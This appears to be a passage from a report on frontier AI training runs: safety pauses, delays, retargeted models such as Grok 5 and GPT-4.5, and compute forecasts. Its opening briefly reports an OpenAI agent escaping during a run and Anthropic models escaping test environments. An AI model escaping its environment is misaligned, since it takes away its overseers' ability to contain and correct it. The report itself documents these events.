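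北京商报 reports that OpenAI will not restart the run in which the agent escaped despite rewards that already penalized such behavior. The company plans a new run with more measures to keep the model to its task. The abandoned run ended early for reasons unrelated to the chips, the network or the loss.

### Anthropic's delayed start

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that more than 100 technical employees were moving from pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving to projects including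 alignment.

StanislavKrym (2026) calls the delay a pause in the title of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, which quotes the passage. But Anthropic had not started the run, and it continued smaller-scale research. In the quoted essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic came closer to a pause earlier in the year, when, according to 北京商报, it stopped non-essential training after its own models escaped from test environments.

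The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group considers this a slight underestimate. The main reason the effect is so small is probably that research continues during the delay, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

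Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it did this throughout the period of rapid AI progress that the group expects, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later in the same model. So a short wait before using every new model can matter more than a longer delay to one run.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the group's estimate, since a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival while hardly changing when the technology arrives.

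### Why a forecaster should count these cases separately

Suppose a forecaster has followed 20 large runs for a combined 1,000 days of training. Three ended because of divergence or faulty hardware. Two paused over safety and resumed, one started late, and the developer of another stopped mentioning it. Three technical failures in 1,000 days imply that a 90-day run has a chance of failing of

1 − *e*^(−90 × 3/1,000) ≈ 24%.

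Counting all seven cases as failures would give 47%, nearly twice as much. The paused runs should add their days of actual training to the total but no failures, and the late run should add nothing until it starts. The silent run is harder to count, but the forecaster can include its days up to the last reliable news and leave its outcome open. If it failed for technical reasons, the estimate rises to about 30%.

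A company might describe a technical problem as caution, so its stated reason isn't proof, but in these two cases the evidence for the stated reasons is fairly good. OpenAI published an embarrassing technical report on the September escape. Anthropic transferred staff before its pretraining run had begun, which would be an odd way to hide a failed run.

Pauses matter when forecasting a model's release date. OpenAI has said it may pause again as its models become more capable, according to 北京商报. If larger models are usually more capable, they will also face more pauses, and a forecaster who counts those pauses as failures will wrongly conclude that larger models are harder to train.

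## Plans changed to a smaller model or another purpose

A lab can also keep working toward a planned model but change what it is. Retargeting means changing a planned model's size, name or purpose before release. The lab might:

- cut the number of parameters
- release the model under a name that promises less, such as GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5
- keep the model private and use it as a teacher for smaller ones
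- narrow its purpose, for example from general use to one language or field

A plan that grows from six trillion parameters to ten trillion also counts as retargeted. Releasing a small model first does not count if the lab still intends to build the large one, and neither does withdrawing a model that customers have already used. To identify a case, an outsider needs to know the original plan and have evidence that the plan itself changed, but that evidence is often missing.

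### What a model costs over its lifetime

The main economic reason to shrink a planned model is the cost of running it. Serving needs only the forward pass, at two operations per active parameter per token, so

lifetime compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D* + 2 × *N* × *S*

where *N* and *D* are again the active parameters and training tokens, and *S* is the number of tokens the model processes for users. Serving overtakes training once *S* exceeds 3 × *D*. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 33 trillion training tokens, that happens at 99 trillion tokens. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's developer service was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day. At that rate a model would reach 99 trillion in under twelve days.

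The comparison is rough. Much of the traffic is input, which is cheaper to process than output, and a provider can often reuse earlier computation on it. But generating text one token at a time uses chips much less efficiently than training does.

A smaller model can match a larger one if it trains for longer. The 2024 reanalysis of the Chinchilla data by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues gives, for dense models,

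*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366

Suppose a lab plans a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, and expects to serve 20 trillion tokens. The table shows what smaller models would need to reach the same loss, about 1.96.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Serving FLOP | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
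| 50 billion | 5.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 25 billion | 44 trillion | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |

The 50-billion-parameter model takes about 30% more compute to train but almost a third less overall. Its savings in serving offset the extra training compute after about 3.7 trillion served tokens. Halving the size again goes too far, because the model would need more than twenty times the original data. A model with 12.5 billion parameters could not reach the target with any amount of data, because the loss due to its small size alone exceeds the allowed loss. Under the original 2022 fit, the 50-billion-parameter model has an even larger advantage and also takes less compute to train than the larger model.

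A lab can cut the cost of serving an MoE model without reducing its total parameters by using fewer of them per token. At Kimi K3's ratio of active to total parameters, a six-trillion-parameter model would use about 225 billion parameters per token and a 1.5-trillion-parameter model about 56 billion. The larger model would need four times as much arithmetic per token and memory for its weights. If it used only 56 billion parameters per token, it would still need four times the memory, but about the same arithmetic per token as the smaller model.

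### Turning a large model into a teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger, model called the teacher. It usually goes like this:

1. The lab trains the teacher.
2. It collects prompts that cover what the student should learn.
3. The teacher answers them, often several times each.
4. The lab discards bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number.
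5. The student trains on the remaining answers as if they were ordinary text.

If the lab has access to the teacher's internals, the student can also learn from the full set of probabilities at each position. Its loss is then

−Σ *q*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *q*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for token *i* and *p*ᵢ the student's. Suppose that the teacher gives three possible tokens 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A student that gives the same probabilities has a loss of 0.90, while one that swaps the last two has a loss of 1.12. If the lab trained on ordinary text in which the first token came next, both students would have a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and that example would not reveal the difference between them. Each position therefore carries more information.

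But storing all of the teacher's probabilities at two bytes each, with Qwen's vocabulary of 248,320 entries, would take about half a megabyte per token, or 500 petabytes for a trillion tokens. Labs can instead store probabilities for only the most likely tokens, run the teacher alongside the student, or train on the text alone.

DeepSeek's R1 report of January 2025 compares distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition when trained on R1's answers, and 47.0% when trained directly with reinforcement learning. A distilled model can still inherit its teacher's mistakes, and its smaller size means it can store fewer obscure facts.

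Using a finished model as a teacher takes far less compute than training it. The ten-trillion-parameter model priced earlier would need about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, less than 1% of its pretraining compute. A lab that finds such a model too expensive to sell can therefore still get some value from it by using it as a teacher, as Meta did with Behemoth.

### Grok 5

Musk announced in August 2025 that Grok 5 would start training the following month. In November he told an investment conference that it would have six trillion parameters, and IBTimes UK reported that it was already in training and due in early 2026. According to 凤凰网, he also estimated about a 10% chance that it would achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly the ability to match humans at most intellectual work.

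| Date | Statement about Grok 5 | Implied release |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Six trillion parameters, in training | Early 2026 |
| April 2026 | Seven models in training, including 6 and 10 trillion | – |
| May 2026 | "Currently being trained" (SpaceX filing) | – |
| August 2026 | Will learn from all of SpaceX's data | By the end of 2026 |
| November 2026 | Should beat Claude Opus 5.5 | January or February 2027 |

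Musk did not say in April which of the large models would become Grok 5. On the August 4 earnings call, he said Grok 5 "should be out before the end of this year" (SpaceX, 2026). He said it would draw on everything SpaceX had recorded in 25 years, which he thought would make it by far the best engineer among AI models. On November 10 he told a user that it might take another two or three months. It had not been released by early December.

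Meanwhile xAI released much smaller models. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported in June that a model called V9-Medium had finished training with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as xAI's production model at the time. The production model therefore had around 500 billion, a sixth of what Musk's earlier remarks imply for Grok 4. A weaker source, besthub.dev, also gives a figure of around 500 billion for Grok 4.3. It describes an April roadmap with a one-trillion-parameter model scheduled for early May and a 1.5-trillion-parameter model three weeks later.

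The 1.5-trillion-parameter model, which xAI had also trained on data from the coding tool Cursor, became Grok 4.5. Engineers at SpaceX and Tesla tried it first, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. It was released to the public on July 9, as PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) had announced. This was about six weeks later than the April roadmap implied. Grok 4.6 followed on August 12, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

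Musk had announced Grok 4.6 as a two-trillion-parameter model, but the model released under that name had 1.5 trillion parameters. The larger model may have become Grok 4.7. This is a clear but minor case of retargeting, and it shows that a version number in one of Musk's forecasts does not reliably identify a particular set of weights.

A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for Grok 5's delay if the model is sparse. Training a six-trillion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens, with the same share of parameters active as in K3, would take about 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 235,000 GPUs that SpaceX seemed to have left at Colossus 2 in June could do that in under three days. With 10% of the parameters active, 200 trillion tokens and the GPUs running at half the speed, it would take 71 days. SpaceX had fewer GPUs there at the start of the year and also used them for other work, but pretraining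 alone should not take more than a year.

Software is a better explanation. According to 凤凰网, the team spent six to eight months rewriting its programs for training, reinforcement learning and inference in C and C++, with help from engineers who had written software for SpaceX's satellites and rockets. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that the new programs replaced JAX, a numerical computing library from Google, and SGLang, an open-source system for running models. Musk said the rewrite was one reason development had taken longer.

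Grok 4.8 fits this account. Musk said on September 14 that the 2.5-trillion-parameter model, trained on the new software, would finish pretraining that week and move on to reinforcement learning, 凤凰网 reported. But he was still announcing that move on November 10, eight weeks later. Post-training had also delayed Grok 4.7. A penalty for long answers was probably too strong, and the model gave up on hard tasks too early and failed to check its work carefully.

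If xAI rewrote its training software after the first Grok 5 run had begun, engineers would have had to move the run to the new system or start again. The Grok 5 that xAI releases may therefore not come from the run Musk described in November 2025, although xAI hasn't said so.

Grok 5 is late but not abandoned, because its developer still talks about it, sets new dates and spends resources on it, and no other model has taken its place. Musk renewed the promise in August, September and November. According to a daily.dev summary of TechCrunch's reporting, SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing included a plan to scale Grok to "multiple trillions of parameters".

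Since April, Musk has talked about Grok 5's abilities and data, but xAI has not confirmed its final parameter count. If Grok 5 has six trillion parameters, xAI will have kept to its planned size but released the model late. If xAI gives the name to a model with 2.5 trillion, it will have changed its plan to a smaller model, even if that model performs well. In September, Musk also said that a Grok 4.9 would come between 4.8 and 5, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Several versions of 4.8 were still in testing in December, so to release Grok 5 by February, xAI would have to move much faster than it did in the fall or skip a version.

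### GPT-4.5

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had spent more than 18 months on a model code-named Orion, which it expected to become GPT-5. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, and both fell short of researchers' hopes. In February 2025 Altman wrote that the company would release Orion as GPT-4.5. If the Journal was right about the original plan, OpenAI gave the model a lesser name than it had intended.

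The name GPT-4.5 may also simply reflect the model's increase in compute over GPT-4. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote when the model came out that each half step in the version number stood for roughly ten times more pretraining compute. The GPT-4.5 team members who described the summation bug said that they had set out to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4 and had achieved this in terms of effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more arithmetic.

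OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. It described GPT-4.5 as very large and compute-intensive, and said it was not sure it would keep offering the model to developers. On April 14 it released GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8, said it matched or outperformed GPT-4.5 on many key tasks, and gave developers three months to switch.

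Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found that extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model brought larger gains per unit of compute than more pretraining did. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have cost more and taken longer, while competitors were releasing models every few months. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so the comparison rests on indirect evidence, but GPT-4.5's higher price and quick withdrawal also suggest that it used more.

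### Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic sells its models in three sizes, of which Opus was the largest in 2024. When it released the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June of that year, it promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year. In the fall it removed the promise from its website, and the model never came out.

Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis both reported that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus, but they differed on how well it performed. In November 2024, Bloomberg cited unnamed people who said the model beat the previous Opus in tests, but not by as much as it should have given its size and cost. A month later, SemiAnalysis wrote that the model had scaled as expected. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic used it to write training data and score answers for an improved Sonnet, because this made Sonnet better without making it more expensive to run.

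Amodei denied part of this in January 2025, writing that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in any way in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is the only statement on the record, and it contradicts the teacher story if it covers every version of the model. But Anthropic released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and SemiAnalysis was writing about an improvement to Sonnet. Although his wording is broad, Amodei may have meant only the June version.

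The accounts of Claude 3.5 Opus can therefore support opposite conclusions about large models. Bloomberg described its results as disappointing, while SemiAnalysis described it as a success that was more valuable to Anthropic unreleased. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 at the same price as Claude 3 Opus and has continued the line to Opus 5.5, which is some evidence that it had not given up on its largest size. However, Anthropic keeps its parameter counts secret, so the newer Opus models could be smaller than the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus.

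### AuroraGPT and BharatGen

In May 2023, Intel and Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, presented plans to train scientific models with up to a trillion parameters on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer. The project was named AuroraGPT. The models its team had described in talks by 2025 were far smaller, and the best known had 7 billion parameters.

Aurora has enough memory and computing power to train a trillion-parameter model, so neither explains the difference. Its 63,744 GPUs have 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory each, or about 8.2 petabytes in total, and the standard training state for a trillion parameters would fill 0.2% of that. Even at a modest 100 trillion useful operations per second per GPU, the whole machine could match Kimi K2's pretraining compute in under six days. But Aurora serves scientists in many fields, so no project can have all of it for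 long. Its Intel GPUs also needed software that other labs had not tested on long runs.

BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, won about 989 crore rupees (roughly $110 million) from the Indian government in September 2025 to develop models with up to a trillion parameters. In February 2026 it presented Param2, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters.

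The budget is about right for a sparse trillion-parameter model. A run like Kimi K2's would take about 830,000 GPU-hours on current Nvidia chips and cost just under $10 million at the price Google pays SpaceX. If the final run makes up a tenth of research compute spending, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the whole program would cost a little under $100 million.

A small early model is not evidence that either project changed its target, because a careful lab would also train one first. Still, going from 17 billion to a trillion parameters would be a jump of almost sixty times. Both projects announced models of "up to" a trillion parameters, so a smaller model could satisfy the wording. AuroraGPT has clearly missed its original date of 2024, but showing that either project changed its target would require a revised plan, a reassigned budget or a statement that the largest model was no longer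 coming.

### Does retargeting show that scaling has failed?

Several explanations for a changed plan are at least as plausible as the one some writers give, that larger models no longer bring worthwhile gains. R&D World, for example, suggested that Grok 5, already delayed from the end of 2025, could mark the peak of "Naïve Scaling". But a delay before anyone has tested the model doesn't show how good it is.

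| Explanation | Evidence that would single it out | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| The larger model learned less than expected | A loss above the forecast from smaller runs | Claude 3.5 Opus, in Bloomberg's account |
| It improved, but too little for its price | A cheaper model with similar scores replaces it | GPT-4.5 |
| Other training brought larger gains | The next flagship uses less pretraining | GPT-5 |
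| It was worth more as a teacher | Records of its outputs in another model's training data | Claude 3.5 Opus, in SemiAnalysis's account |
| Software or post-training was not ready | Smaller models on the same system are late too | Grok 5 |
| The project lacked machine time or staff | Small models on a machine that could train large ones | AuroraGPT |

Only the first row would count against the scaling laws themselves, and no lab has published the loss measurements needed to show that it applies to any of these cases. Unnamed employees' disappointment is weak evidence for it, because they may have expected more than the laws predicted.

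The scaling laws predict modest gains anyway. In the 2024 fit, training with ten times the compute of the 100-billion-parameter model above, divided well between parameters and data, lowers the loss from about 1.96 to 1.91. The larger model has about three times as many parameters, so each token costs about three times as much to serve. Whether customers will pay that much more depends on how much a 2% lower loss improves results on their tasks. A lab can therefore decide not to release the model even if its loss matches the prediction exactly.

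The larger models of 2026 make it unlikely that scaling has failed in general. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all released models with more total parameters than any they had published before, and xAI went from about 500 billion parameters in the spring to 2.5 trillion in Grok 4.8. These companies had to pay for the extra memory, so they must have expected some benefit. But the Chinese models are very sparse. K3 has almost a trillion more total parameters than were planned for Behemoth, but about a third as many active ones. The success of these sparse models supports adding experts, but is little evidence of whether a model with several hundred billion active parameters would be worth running.

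Labs can also improve a model without adding parameters. 凤凰网 cites GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in early December 2026. The model has 750 billion parameters and passes data through some of its layers repeatedly, and it reportedly performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion. Running a layer twice doubles the arithmetic in that layer but uses no more memory for weights, so this method suits a lab that is short of memory rather than computing power.

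Grok 5 will be a weak test of scaling. As 凤凰网 points out, one model can't prove or disprove the scaling laws, and xAI hasn't published its final size, active parameter count or training compute. The model will also differ from Grok 4.8 in its data and perhaps its post-training, either of which could improve its scores. xAI could provide much better evidence from the seven models it said it was training in April. If several of them share the same data and design, comparing their losses would show whether going from one or two trillion parameters to six or ten helped as much as expected from the smaller models.

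## Forecasts of feasible size and their record

When Musk announced a ten-trillion-parameter model, he was in effect forecasting that xAI could train it. Independent forecasters judge what is feasible mostly by three methods:

- Extending a trend. The forecaster measures past growth and assumes it will continue. If the largest runs use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and grow fourfold a year, they will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six years.
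- Modeling the bottlenecks. The forecaster estimates the largest run that each input, such as power or chips, would allow, and takes the smallest.
- Counting similar plans. The share that succeeded is a base rate, a starting estimate for the next plan of the same kind.

Extrapolating a trend predicts what developers will do if they carry on as before, while a bottleneck model estimates what they could do if they chose to pay for it. Both usually leave out changes of mind, weak results and software delays, which a base rate includes.

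### Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that one developer could get roughly 10 to 40% of the available power or chips.

| Bottleneck | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
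| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. The cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch expected power to be the first limit and chips the second.

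The power estimate starts from Llama 3 405B, whose 16,000 GPUs needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long, which together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need

27 megawatts × 5,000/24 ≈ 5.6 gigawatts.

Epoch AI projected that the power capacity of American data centers would grow from about 40 to 90 gigawatts, of which 30 would be available for AI. If the largest company had a third of those 30 gigawatts and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts, which is just enough to power it.

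The data estimate has the widest range, partly because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, *D* tokens suit a model with *D*/20 parameters, so the run takes 6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3*D*² FLOP. A fiftyfold range in tokens therefore becomes a 2,500-fold range in compute. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text and that images and video might each add about as much. It left out synthetic data, which is text written by models.

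Latency limits the size of a training run because a model must process batches one after another, and each batch must pass through the layers in order. Epoch AI put the minimum delay within one server at about 120 microseconds per layer. A model with 1,000 layers would need 0.12 seconds per batch and could process about 200 million batches in nine months. With 60 million tokens in each batch, that allows a run of about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. Communication between servers adds delay and lowers this limit. Larger batches raise the limit, and DeepSeek already used 94 million tokens per batch for V4-Pro.

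The lowest of several uncertain limits tends to be lower than the estimate for any one of them. If power and chips each had a 50% chance of allowing a given training run, and the two were independent, there would be only a 25% chance that both would allow it. Epoch AI accounted for this by simulating many combinations of limits. It also assumed that power and chip production would tend to grow together, since the same investment drives both.

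### How the study looks in 2026

Chip packaging capacity has grown at close to the highest rate that Epoch AI's study assumed for GPU production, which was 30 to 100% a year. The study cited a projection of 33,000 to 35,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of 2024. AsiaAI.FYI's estimate of 130,000 a month for the end of 2026 implies that capacity nearly doubled each year.

Epoch AI did not expect a shortage of the silicon wafers themselves, because GPUs used only a small part of TSMC's advanced production in 2024. By September 2026, TSMC's newest processes were in short supply too. Chip manufacturing as a whole seems to have become a tighter limit than power, though the study had ranked power as the tighter one.

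The assumption that a company could devote 80% of its AI capacity to one run also looks generous. Epoch AI's later spending estimates imply that OpenAI used about 5% of its yearly compute for final training runs. That is equivalent to running 80% of its chips for 23 days, and a six-month run at 80% would use eight times as much. The forecast of what is feasible can still be right, but a lab would have to devote a much larger share of its compute to final training runs than OpenAI did.

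So far the trend has held. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The largest known run it lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth within that range from Grok 4's release in July 2025 would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP between late 2028 and late 2029. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, also extends the trend, to 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it was written. That would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP if Grok 4 was the starting point. But the leading labs don't publish their training compute, so outsiders may learn of a slowdown late.

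### Longer waits for larger clusters

In 2025 Epoch AI published an argument that growth in compute would soon slow. The premises are:

1. The return on more AI compute is uncertain, and each step up now costs tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. Investors will therefore pay for one step at a time and wait to see what it earns.
3. Larger steps depend on things that take longer to build.

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
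|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center and power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time, the period between planning it and deploying the result. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

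Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold increases, so the delays have to accumulate to reach five years. One calculation that comes close treats each 2.2-fold increase as a step for which investors wait. Such a step is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each one takes 0.34 years longer than the last (1 year, then 1.34, then 1.68). The 5.3 steps then take 9.3 years, which moves the date from late 2030 to late 2034.

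The projected date for the trillion-dollar cluster is sensitive to the assumed increase in lead time. Epoch AI allows that a tenfold increase might add only four months, in which case the same calculation puts the cluster's arrival in early 2032.

Epoch AI also names several ways to shorten the wait. Companies can build quickly, as xAI did when it finished the first part of Colossus in 122 days, and they can apply for permits before they have the money. Investors might learn to predict returns from benchmarks instead of waiting for sales.

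Premise 2 is the weakest. A long lead time doesn't slow growth if orders overlap. A company that places an order every year, each three years ahead, still receives new capacity every year. Growth slows only if the company waits for results before it orders again. Anthropic's conditional and cancellable contracts suggest a middle course, because they let it reserve capacity before it knows what its last purchase will earn.

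The 2026 figures show no slowdown yet. According to the November summaries on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These growth rates aren't directly comparable with the 2.2-fold growth in OpenAI's compute stock, because spending also rises when chips or rentals become more expensive.

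Planned power capacity, however, suggests that growth will slow slightly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and expected "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The longest waits in the argument begin at around $300 billion, far above the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, so that part of the argument has not yet been tested.

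The argument also concerns a lab's total compute. Epoch AI notes that training runs could keep growing fivefold for another one or two years if labs gave them a larger share of it.

### Why a compute forecast is not a size forecast

To turn a compute forecast into a parameter count, a forecaster has to choose *r*, the number of training tokens per active parameter. Then *D* = *rN*, and the usual formula gives

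*C* = 6*rN*², so *N* = √(*C*/6*r*).

For 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, *N* is about 41 trillion. The last column of the table assumes that the model activates the same share of its parameters as Kimi K3.

| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | 1,090 trillion |
| 100 | 18 trillion | 1,800 trillion | 490 trillion |
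| 670 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 7 trillion | 4,700 trillion | 190 trillion |
| 2,500 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 3.7 trillion | 9,100 trillion | 97 trillion |

A single compute forecast therefore allows an elevenfold range of model sizes, even with sparsity fixed. A dense model in the last row would have 3.7 trillion parameters, only slightly more than Musk's remarks imply for Grok 4.

Existing models also show that parameter count need not rise in proportion to training compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it probably has less than twice as many parameters. The sparse ten-trillion-parameter run described earlier needs 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

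Memory for serving may also limit models to much smaller sizes than training compute does. By the rough limit of one parameter per byte, a GB300 rack can serve a model with about 20 trillion parameters, far fewer than any total in the table. A lab with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP available would have good reason to train a smaller model and use the rest of the compute for more data or reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's 2024 study includes some very large parameter counts as steps in a calculation. For example, it estimates that delays within a server would limit a nine-month training run to a model with 700 trillion parameters, but it does not predict that anyone will build one.

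### The 100-trillion-parameter predictions

Forecasters who predicted size directly have done badly. On April 12, 2021, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the company's annual conference to expect "100 trillion plus parameter models by 2023", according to Rev's *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12* (2021). He said model sizes were doubling every two and a half months.

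The slide behind this claim, in Nvidia's *GTC21 Jensen Huang Keynote* (2021), plots seven models, from ELMo with 94 million parameters in 2018 to GPT-3 with 175 billion in 2020. That is almost 11 doublings in about 27 months, so the claimed rate was correct for those models. Extending it from GPT-3 would give 100 trillion parameters by the spring of 2022, a little earlier than the date Huang gave.

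The trend couldn't continue because it had started with models that were very cheap to train. In the same speech, Huang said that a one-trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on Nvidia's Selene supercomputer. At that rate, a dense model 100 times as large would take 25 to 33 years on the same text. Nvidia's *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing* cites an estimate of $12 million for training GPT-3. At the same cost per operation and with the same text, a 100-trillion-parameter model would cost about $7 billion. Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia researcher, foresaw runs costing over a billion dollars, but said such a model would need to "reinvent an entire company".

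OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws recommended about five times as many parameters and twice as much text for every tenfold increase in compute, according to *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast from early 2023. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 64 times as much as GPT-3. Under the 2020 rule, that much compute would suit a dense model with about 3.2 trillion parameters. Under the 2022 rule, at 20 tokens per parameter, it would suit one with 0.4 trillion, an eighth of the size a forecast based on the older advice would give.

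Whether Huang's forecast failed also depends on what counts as a model. The BaGuaLu project reported in 2022 that it could train 174 trillion parameters. But as a forecast of models that people would fully train and use, Huang's was too high by a factor of more than 50, since the largest model of disclosed size in December 2026 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

The British chip company Graphcore planned for even larger models. In *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer*, Toon and Knowles (2022) promised a machine by 2024 that would cost about $120 million and support models with 500 trillion parameters. It would have up to 4 petabytes of memory and perform over 10¹⁹ operations per second.

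These specifications show that a machine could be said to "support" a model without being practical for training it. Four petabytes is 8 bytes per parameter, half of what the standard training state requires. Even if a model of that size were as sparse as K3, training it on 40 trillion tokens would take about 14 years at 10¹⁹ operations per second. The machine never arrived. SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024 for a reported $500 million to $600 million, far below its earlier valuation of $2.8 billion, according to Turing Post.

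The rumor that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters also began with a chip company. In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, chief executive of Cerebras, told Wired, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He said it would not be ready for several years. That same month Cerebras announced that a cluster of its machines could support 120 trillion parameters, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021).

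In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, the writer admits that he helped spread the figure for GPT-4's parameter count. His September 2021 article stated it as fact in the headline and shortened "several years" to "a few years". Altman denied the number at an online meetup soon afterwards, but the writer did not publish a correction until April 2022. After ChatGPT came out, charts comparing GPT-3 with a vastly larger GPT-4 still went viral. Altman called the claim "complete bullshit" in an interview quoted by Futurism. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters*, a later leak put the model at about 1.76 trillion parameters, in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design with eight parts of 220 billion each.

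All three predictions came from companies that sold AI hardware, and all compared AI systems to the brain, so they are not independent support for one another. Huang mentioned the brain's roughly 125 trillion synapses, and Cerebras described its machines as "brain-scale". AIwire (2022) reported that Graphcore's Simon Knowles compared the brain's hundreds of trillions of connections with the trillion parameters of the largest models, and concluded that two or three more orders of magnitude were needed. A synapse count does not show how many parameters a language model needs, or what a company can afford to train.

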